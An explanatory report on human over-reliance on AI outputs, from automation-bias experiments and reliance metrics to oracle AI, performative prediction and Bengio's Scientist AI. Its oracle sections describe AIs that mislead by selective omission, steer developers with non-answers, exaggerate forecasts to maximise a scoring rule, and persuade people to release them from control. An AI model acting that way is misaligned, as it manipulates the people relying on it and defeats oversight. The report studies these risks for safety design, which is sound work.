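# Over-reliance on AI outputs and the conditions for effective human oversight

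## What over-reliance means and how it is measured

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence means following an AI system's output when that output is wrong. Most research on it concerns decisions in which the system makes a recommendation, such as a diagnosis or a forecast of whether a borrower will repay a loan, and a person with the authority to override it makes the final choice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that researchers and policymakers have often recommended keeping such a person as a last line of defence against the system's failures. This helps only if the person can distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones, which people in experiments often fail to do.

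People now also act on AI answers that they could not have produced themselves and cannot easily check. A common recommendation is to read such answers more critically, but it is less clear whether this would eliminate the AI's influence or only reduce the number of mistakes people make because of it.

Reliance is behaviour: acting on an AI's output, whatever one thinks of it. Trust is an attitude, and people can rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available. Under-reliance means rejecting an output that is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right outputs from wrong ones and acting on the difference. To judge whether reliance was appropriate, a researcher needs a ground truth,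 or known correct answer, which many everyday decisions lack.

Other terms describe how a person comes to accept an output. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. Uncritical acceptance is adopting an output without weighing it against reasons, evidence or one's own prior view. Deference is adopting an answer because of who or what gave it, which may be reasonable, as it is for most patients who defer to a radiologist. None of these is the same as over-reliance. Someone who uncritically accepts every output of a system that happens to be right has made no mistake, while someone who adopts a wrong answer has over-relied even if they studied it carefully and found it convincing.

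Influence is the difference an AI's output makes to what people believe, choose or do, and it doesn't necessarily lead to error. Suppose a reviewer answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 60 right, while an AI gets 80 right and its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. They will disagree on about 44 questions, with the AI right on 32 and the reviewer right on 12. Always deferring to the AI would change 44 of the reviewer's answers and leave 80 right. A reviewer who examined each disagreement perfectly would defer only where the AI was right, changing 32 answers and ending with 92 right. The reviewer would then adopt none of the AI's mistakes, yet almost three quarters of its influence would remain. So for questions with a correct answer, a good system should still influence people who examine its answers critically. Experiments are needed to show whether people can examine answers anywhere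 near that well.

### Origins in control rooms and cockpits

The problem is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated because they considered the operator unreliable, then left the operator to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement makes the operator's job harder, and makes the operator's contribution more crucial as the control system improves. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring them to keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade when operators seldom use them.

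Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking operators to check an automatic system that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how the operator could know which of the computer's decisions to accept. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Operators could at most check, at a higher level, whether the decisions looked acceptable. Where they had to follow the details, the computer would need to decide by methods and at a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2018) credits Bainbridge's paper with a profound influence on later thinking about automation but, as its title suggests, considers the problems unresolved.

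Aviation psychologists named the problem and began to measure it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. They used the term "automation bias" for two kinds of error that people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking and thinking for themselves. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Over-reliance, as this report uses the term, is closest to commission error.

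Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that virtually all the pilots in a simulator study shut down an engine after a false warning message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs of one it would be safer to leave the engine running. People's reports of their own caution are therefore weak evidence of how they will act.

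The clearest early numbers come from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA from the late 1990s. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while pressing buttons in response to gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that displayed a message when something needed a response. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, gave no message six times when one was needed, and gave a wrong directive six times. Skitka told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always correct, so they could have caught every error by glancing at the instruments.

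Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that its directives were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed the wrong ones. The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those who worked alone. An aid can cause new errors and still leave people better off, which is one reason why a count of those errors alone is a poor guide to whether to use one.

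In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested some remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

### The standard experiment

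Most current studies borrow their design from older research on human advice, which calls the person who decides the "judge" and the source of advice the "advisor". The participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Without the initial answer, researchers cannot tell whether the AI persuaded the participant or the participant would have given the same final answer anyway.

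For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a participant guesses that a jar holds 200 beans, sees an AI estimate of 300 and then settles on 230, the weight given to the advice is the shift of 30 divided by the initial gap of 100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that the participant adopted it. The weight is undefined when the initial guess equals the advice. The formula does not include the true number of beans, so it measures how much the advice influenced the participant but not whether that influence was good or bad.

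The simplest measures of reliance on multiple-choice questions count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, because when they agree, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or their own judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the AI's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance in general similarly, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's.

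To account for correctness, researchers split the disagreements by who was right. They measure how often people switch to right advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they switch to wrong advice after a right one. Both rates are needed to see whether people can tell good advice from bad, as the control group in an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. One hundred participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice arranged to be right half the time. When participants had started out wrong and the advice was right, they switched in 30% of cases, which Schemmer and colleagues read as severe under-reliance. When participants had started out right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 72% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise bad advice. But this means they switched in the other 28%, about as often as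 when the advice was right. That suggests a general reluctance to change their minds more than an ability to judge the advice. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

Schoeffer and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the design. Many people at work see the AI's recommendation together with the case and never form an answer of their own, and asking for one first may anchor people to it. Laboratory figures may therefore understate how strongly AI advice influences people in ordinary use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty collected an initial answer, and 20 used lay people or online crowd workers, although professionals doing their own jobs would have been preferable.

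Their review also found that researchers score the same behaviour in incompatible ways. Suppose the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong. Under an older convention, this counts as over-reliance because the person ended up with a wrong recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because the AI changed nothing. Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance by totals, so a person over-relies by following more of the AI's outputs than the AI gets right. Comparing over-reliance rates across studies therefore requires checking which convention each one used.

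### When review improves on the AI

A person who reviews an AI's answers can do better than they would without the AI and still do worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right, and a reviewer follows 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The reviewer has some skill, since they follow right answers twice as often as wrong ones. They follow 64 of the 80 right answers and introduce errors by rejecting the other 16. They also reject 12 of the 20 wrong answers, and each of these rejections produces a correct answer because there are only two options. The final score is 64 + 12 = 76, four points below the AI alone.

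The general condition follows from the same bookkeeping. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the reviewer rejects. The final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

Review improves on the AI only if this exceeds *a*, which means that (1 − *a*)*w* must be greater than *ar*. Rearranged:

*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

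The reviewer's rejection rate for wrong answers, divided by the rejection rate for right ones, must exceed the AI's odds of being right. The reviewer in the example rejected 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a ratio of 3, but an 80% accurate AI requires a ratio above 4. The required ratio rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate.

| AI accuracy | Ratio the reviewer must exceed | Right answers the reviewer can afford to reject, if catching 60% of wrong ones | Final score of the reviewer in the example |
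|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | under 15% | 76% |
| 95% | 19 | under 3.2% | 79% |
| 99% | 99 | under 0.6% | 79.8% |

The same reviewer who lowers an 80% accurate system's accuracy by four percentage points lowers a 99% accurate system's by about 19. This quantifies Bainbridge's irony that better automation makes the supervisor's job harder.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a reviewer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones cannot, on average, beat an AI that is right more than half the time. Such a reviewer rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the ratio of the two rates is 1. With a 70% accurate AI, a reviewer who follows a random 70% of its answers can expect to be right 58% of the time. They also prove that even a skilled reviewer can reject only a limited share of answers before doing worse than the AI alone. With a 95% accurate AI, anyone who rejects more than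 10% of its answers will be less accurate than the AI, because only 5% are wrong and the mistaken rejections will outnumber the justified ones.

The condition assumes two options and equal harm from both kinds of mistake. With more than two options, rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the reviewer then finds the right one, so a reviewer who finds it half the time needs twice the ratio. Unequal harms can lower the required ratio. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ratio falls to a tenth, from 19 to 1.9 for a 95% accurate AI. A reviewer can then make the decisions less accurate overall and still reduce the total harm.

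The condition also covers only the answers an AI actually gives. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid issued 94 directives, of which 88 were right. To improve on them, students had to reject wrong directives at nearly 15 times the rate at which they failed to carry out right ones. They rejected about 35% of the wrong directives and failed to carry out about 6% of the right ones, a ratio of roughly 6. As a result, they scored about 85 on those 94 events, where the aid alone would have scored 88. But they also caught an average of 3.56 of the six events for which the aid displayed nothing, so in total they finished less than a point above the aid.

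## How an AI that only answers questions can still influence people

The students in Skitka's experiments could check every directive against instruments that were always right, but people who consult an AI far more capable than they are may have no comparable check. Philosophers and AI researchers have studied this situation by imagining an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a forum that hosted much of the debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea appealed to people worried about dangerous AI because a system that cannot move money or operate machinery seems to leave every decision to humans.

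*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, concluded that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would probably be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous. Part of the difficulty is that a useful answer has to leave things out. Suppose a government asks an oracle how to reduce unemployment. A complete account of what each policy would do to every household and firm might be true, but nobody could read it. The oracle has to simplify the account into human concepts such as "job", "cost" and "fair", and decide which consequences people would want to hear about. The question doesn't specify which ones those are. An oracle with a poor grasp of what people care about could mislead them without saying anything false, and one with aims of its own could do so deliberately.

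Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that adding a second AI, an "interpreter" that simplifies the oracle's raw output for people, does not remove the problem. The interpreter would decide what to leave out, and people would see only its version. An interpreter too simple to understand the raw output would miss things that matter, while one capable enough to understand everything would leave people relying on another system whose answers they cannot check.

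Refusing to answer can influence people too. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that an oracle could steer development even by repeatedly answering "undetermined". If its developers responded to each such answer by giving it more data or computing power, or by dropping that line of questions for another, the pattern of non-answers would shape what they build.

For these reasons they preferred questions whose answers people can understand, check and act on in ways that can be undone. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. A hospital can try a new rota on one ward and go back to the old one if it fails. Restricting an oracle to such questions limits the damage from a bad answer, but it also rules out many of the questions people would most want to ask it.

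### Does influence need uncritical acceptance?

Accepting an AI's answers uncritically matters most when an answer is false. A person who checks the answer and finds the error will not act on it, but checking helps only with errors the person is able to find.

An AI's influence through its choice of which options to mention is harder to resist. Suppose a town council asks for ways to prevent flooding, and the AI describes three of the ten that would work. The councillors can verify every sentence, commission their own costings and argue about the options for months, but they will still choose one of the three unless someone thinks to look further. Their scrutiny reduces the AI's influence only over which of the three they pick. They could search for alternatives, but they probably asked the AI because they couldn't do that well themselves.

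Critical readers are better able to resist framing. An oracle might report that 90 out of 100 patients survive an operation, or that 10 out of 100 die. Patients who know that wording can sway them can work out either version from the other. This is harder when the oracle frames an issue by choosing which aspect to discuss, such as the cost of a housing policy or its fairness.

Good arguments influence people because people think critically about them. Someone who changes their mind after an AI points out a consideration they had missed has weighed the answer against their own view and found it better. Influence therefore doesn't require uncritical acceptance, and experiments can measure how often AI arguments persuade people in this way. Such influence isn't always benign, because on a question with strong arguments on both sides, an AI that presented only one side could lead careful readers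 to whichever conclusion it argued for.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts can influence people even when they are accurate, complete and neutrally worded. Suppose a widely trusted oracle forecasts what share of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week. If the forecast is below 50%, 10% of them withdraw, for ordinary reasons. If it is above 50%, 90% withdraw, because they expect the bank to run out of cash. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because only 10% would withdraw. The only forecasts that would come true are 10% and 90%. An oracle required to be accurate could give either, and which one it gives determines whether the bank survives.

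This can happen even when depositors are careful. A careful depositor who hears a forecast of 90% will correctly reason that others have heard it too, that the bank cannot pay everyone at once, and that it is best to be near the front of the queue. Checking the oracle's track record would only strengthen this reasoning, since its past forecasts came true. The effect still requires people to rely on the forecast, because it would change nothing if nobody acted on it.

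Economists have known for about a century that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts can influence events and still match them. In machine learning, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the subject a general mathematical framework and called predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they aim to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the examples of stock price models, which guide traders, and the property website Zillow's house price estimates, which affect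 sale prices.

Developers usually respond to a model that has become inaccurate by retraining it on newer data. Perdomo and Zrnic's team asked when this process settles down, and called the resting point "performatively stable", meaning that the model is the best fit to the data its own predictions produce. In the bank example, if the model first forecasts that 40% will withdraw, 10% do, and after retraining it forecasts 10% from then on. If it first forecasts 60%, 90% withdraw, and its forecast settles at 90%. Whether there is a bank run therefore depends on the forecast the developers started with, even though neither they nor the model had any preference about the outcome.

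Perdomo later proved that a learning algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes they influence, provided that the forecasts affect only the outcomes and not the characteristics on which the model bases them. To someone comparing forecasts with results, such a model can look like an excellent predictor that has no effect on the world, but Perdomo also showed that it can be a very poor predictor. Suppose that any student given a 50% chance of success would then have exactly that chance, while any student forecast to be certain to succeed or certain to fail would do so. Giving every student a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that half of the students given that chance would succeed, but the forecasts would not distinguish those who succeed from those who fail.

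#### What an oracle gains by being wrong

The oracle described so far has no reason to prefer one outcome to another, but rewarding it for accuracy can give it one. Forecasters are often paid or trained with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast earns the highest expected score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast does not affect the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

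Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped that assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability *p* of a bank run, and readers respond so that the true probability becomes

*q* = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, because each makes the final term zero. Now suppose the newspaper rewards the AI with the quadratic scoring rule, for which the expected score is

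2[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] − *p*² − (1 − *p*)²

Accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% each score 0.82, while the accurate forecast of 60% scores only 0.52, because the rule gives higher scores when the outcome is easier to predict. A forecast of 100% raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and scores 0.892, higher than any of the accurate forecasts. The AI would therefore maximise its score by exaggerating the danger.

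Oesterheld and Treutlein's team proved that when a forecast can influence the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which the only accurate forecast is not the one that scores best. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, except possibly where it assigns some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For questions with two possible outcomes, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate if the forecast's influence has a known limit, but they proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

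*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), in which a company sets up a forecasting system to be as accurate as possible, but it interferes with the world in ways that nobody intended. Stocks rise because the system forecast that they would, and people vote on the basis of its predictions. The system may also make the world more predictable. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes "learning", where a forecaster reduces its errors by finding patterns that already exist, from "steering", where it does so by changing people's behaviour to fit its forecasts. The paper uses "performative power" to describe how far a platform can steer people with its predictions. An oracle that everybody consults would have far more of this power than one analyst among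 thousands.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove the AI's incentive to steer people. The proposal assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it has the goal of escaping its developers' control, and some answer would persuade people to release it.

1. Someone asks a question about a measurable quantity, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer.
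2. A random process decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call hiding it an "erasure", and make it rare.
3. If there is no erasure, the developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

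The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it has no reason to manipulate readers. An unread answer can't affect the result, so the oracle's best strategy is to report what it expects would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Erasures are rare, and the oracle has to answer before it could know whether one will happen, so people can still use the answers they do read.

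Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the forecast, each company earned a fixed profit. When investors and customers saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network was a counterfactual oracle, meaning it learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not when forecasts were published. For a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network predicted 6 and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true after publication, but a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give it.

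A counterfactual oracle therefore gives up some accuracy in exchange for safety, but its forecasts can still influence people. If a rumour would lead 60% of a bank's depositors to withdraw their money without any published forecast, the oracle would forecast 60%. Publishing that number would then cause 90% to withdraw, as in the earlier example, and the bank would fail even though the oracle had not chosen the number for its effect.

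The automated system must also be able to score the answer without human help, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that system. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and records the result for the scoring system. The developers cannot respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because if the first oracle anticipates this, it will forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer. These restrictions exclude many questions about what people ought to do, since no later measurement settles who was right.

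Armstrong and O'Rourke also considered limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. That makes it hard for the oracle to include a persuasive message, but a single word can be enough to start a bank run. They warned that the worst questions for this kind of oracle are those where giving an answer makes an unlikely outcome likely.

### Would a tool without goals be different?

A counterfactual oracle pursues rewards, and its design is meant to make that pursuit harmless. Another approach is to build a system with no goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that researchers worried about AI had neglected this possibility. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. A much more capable "tool AI" could calculate which action would best achieve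 a stated aim, then show the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. The user could then reject the plan or change the aim, whereas an "agent" would carry the plan out itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, disputed the comparison between tool AI and a route planner in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. A route planner can show everything relevant because drivers care about only a few things, such as time and distance. A plan to cure a disease has too many consequences to list, so the software would have to choose which to show. It would need a good model of what people value to do that, which is much of what makes a safe agent hard to build. People also might not understand the plan well enough to spot its flaws.

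Both had a point. Requiring a human decision prevents an AI from acting before anyone can object, and seeing alternatives makes it easier to reject a bad plan. But Yudkowsky's objection applies to the display itself, because the more complicated the plan, the more the user's decision depends on what the tool shows. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had made the same argument about simplifying answers.

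Yudkowsky had also argued, in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that an oracle could not really be free of goals. According to LessWrong's summary, few of the many possible beliefs are correct, so any system that reliably arrives at correct ones must be optimising for correctness. More computing power would help it do this, so it might try to acquire some. The argument depends on whether optimising beliefs to fit the evidence leads a system to try to change the world. A training process could select for accurate beliefs without ever rewarding attempts to change the world, but the resulting system might still have goals.

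### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build an alternative to today's leading models.

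*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true, given the evidence in its training data. The predictor would differ from a chatbot in two ways. First, its training data would label most text as a record of what somebody said, and reserve a separate format for measurements, proofs and hypotheses about the world. The predictor could then learn from a thousand people who say that the earth is flat without treating the claim as true. Second, training would never reward the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property "consequence invariance".

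The predictor is still meant to forecast the effects of its own forecasts. For the bank, it would estimate how many people would withdraw if the system published 10%, and how many if it published 90%. If several forecasts would come true once published, separate code called the scaffold, not the predictor, chooses between them. It uses explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast least likely to lead to a specified harm. If no forecast would come true, the scaffold can pick the one that comes closest. Another check, the guardrail, withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of the specified harm too much.

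This improves on an oracle whose choice between accurate forecasts depends on accidents of training. It makes the choice visible, so that somebody can be responsible for it, but the influence remains because one published number would still save the bank and the other would still destroy it. The designers must also say in advance which harms count. Bengio and Richardson's team call this a very difficult question and leave it unresolved. Withholding an answer might also be unsafe. If depositors know that the system withholds dangerous forecasts, its silence could start the run. The 2026 proposal assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and says that other situations need a separate analysis.

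Its central theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail. The probability of this is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and Richardson's team argue that both numbers should be small, because causing a major harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards that coordination. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. However, the theorem doesn't assume independence, and nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. It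 also doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A single honest forecast might be enough to start a bank run, so in that case safety depends on the scaffold and the guardrail.

The programme has also moved away from the pure oracle. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that companies want agents, and that the next step after a guardrail for existing AI systems would be an agent built from the predictor. Anyone can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the action with the highest probability. Critics had treated this ease of conversion as a weakness, but Bengio now presents it as a route to capable agents. He argues that training the agent and the guardrail together would stop one from exploiting the other's mistakes.

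The evidence so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* does not supply a finished method for labelling the training data, and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. In the interview, Bengio said the plan was to start with a rough version that would probably not satisfy all the conditions of the mathematics. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the system as one that researchers were building. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and expect it to arrive too late to matter because leading models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

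## When deferring is reasonable and what checking costs

Even if Bengio and Richardson's predictor worked as designed, most people could not check its probabilities. They already cannot check most of what human experts tell them. Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read the studies, and fewer could assess them. Philosophers have debated when it is reasonable to believe something because an expert does, and much of what they concluded applies to AI.

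In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that deferring to experts is often the rational choice. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if they have never looked into the question, lack the training to do so, and cannot understand the expert's evidence. Someone who refused to rely on experts for anything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig accepted that being rational therefore sometimes means "passively and uncritically accepting what we are given to believe".

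Getting a second opinion does not avoid this dependence, because it means relying on another expert. Laypeople can raise objections, but Hardwig thought they must let experts judge whether the objections are any good. The main exception is when they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly.

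Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data, which five groups then divided up and analysed. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any member.

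Hardwig's argument is harder to apply to an AI. A chain of experts relying on experts has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and in the physics example at least one author had each piece of it. If an AI gives an answer that nobody has examined, the chain ends with the AI. Hardwig's layperson also relies on the expert having done a long and systematic inquiry, and a physicist's career is good evidence of that. An AI's answer can read the same whether the system calculated carefully or guessed.

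### Should an expert's view replace your own?

In 2012, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig. According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she held that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being further evidence to weigh against them. The person still has those reasons but sets them aside, as a driver stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. This is justified if the person has conscientiously judged that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out alone.

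The main argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, but you sometimes overrule it. Your error rate falls to the authority's only in the cases where you follow it, so you would do best to follow it every time. Zagzebski added an example from psychology, in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People tend to predict green 75% of the time, so they are right in only 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats choose green every time and are right in 75% of cases.

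Lackey objected that people who set their own reasons aside could not recognise an absurd instruction. Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can see that the instruction is absurd only by weighing it against what they already know about pills, and Zagzebski's view rules that out. The view also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and it would make cult members rational in believing their leader. Anyone who later lost faith in their authority would have little independent evidence to rely on.

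Lackey proposed treating experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else. Their word can be strong enough to outweigh the other evidence nearly every time. She suggested that people would do better than the rats if they followed an authority except when they knew it was wrong, were certain it was wrong, or found its claim highly doubtful.

Only the exception for knowledge is sure to help, since nobody can know something false. Suppose someone is certain of their answers to 1,000 yes/no questions and is right on 98% of them, while an AI is right on 99% and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. They will disagree on about 30 questions, and the AI will be right on about 20 of those. This person would be less accurate if they overruled the AI whenever they felt certain than if they deferred to it. Lackey is right that people should not set their own evidence aside, because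 they would then miss errors like the 4,000 pills, but that evidence should rarely outweigh the answer of an AI that is much more accurate than they are.

### How a novice can judge an AI

Goldman objected to Hardwig's description of a layperson's reliance on experts as "blind". *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) examines how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records. Goldman was writing about people, but each kind of evidence has a counterpart for AI.

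Novices usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because judging the premises requires expertise. Goldman suggested that they can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, the first probably knows more. Goldman considered quick and smooth replies a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. They are weaker still for a chatbot, which can produce a fluent reply to almost anything, including a correct objection. Lackey suggested that laypeople look for advisers who explain clearly and listen well, but a chatbot can be patient and clear while being wrong. Arguments remain good evidence when the reader can check each step.

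Agreement between sources is evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing, even if the guru is usually right. To measure what a second opinion adds, Goldman compared the probability that the second source agrees when the first is right with the probability that it agrees when the first is wrong. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the factor by which the agreement should multiply the odds that the answer is correct.

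Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes/no questions, so the odds in favour of any answer are 9 to 1. If a second AI is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the second AI instead agrees with 95% of the first one's right answers and repeats 60% of its mistakes, the factor is only 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and agreement raises the probability from 90% to about 93%. AI systems often learn from overlapping data, and several products may run on the same underlying model, so agreement among three chatbots may be much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

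An AI's closest equivalent to a credential is a test result. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading AI of 2026 scores about 94%. By that standard, many AI systems have better credentials than the people who supervise them. But a degree is useful partly because someone who can pass the exams can probably handle related work. This is less safe to assume of an AI, whose strengths and weaknesses may not follow the human pattern. Its test results are therefore good evidence mainly about questions like those on the test.

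Novices can often find out about an expert's interests even when they can't follow the expert's reasoning. Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user can find out whether an AI's developer sells advertising or profits when people spend longer talking to it, but it is much harder to tell whether these incentives affected a particular answer. If most developers have similar incentives, comparing their products won't reveal the bias. Goldman raised the same problem about biases that affect a whole profession.

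Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice in 2001 could not have predicted whether an eclipse would occur over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether an expert's forecast was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. Track records can be even better evidence for AI than for people, because researchers can test the same system on thousands of questions with known answers.

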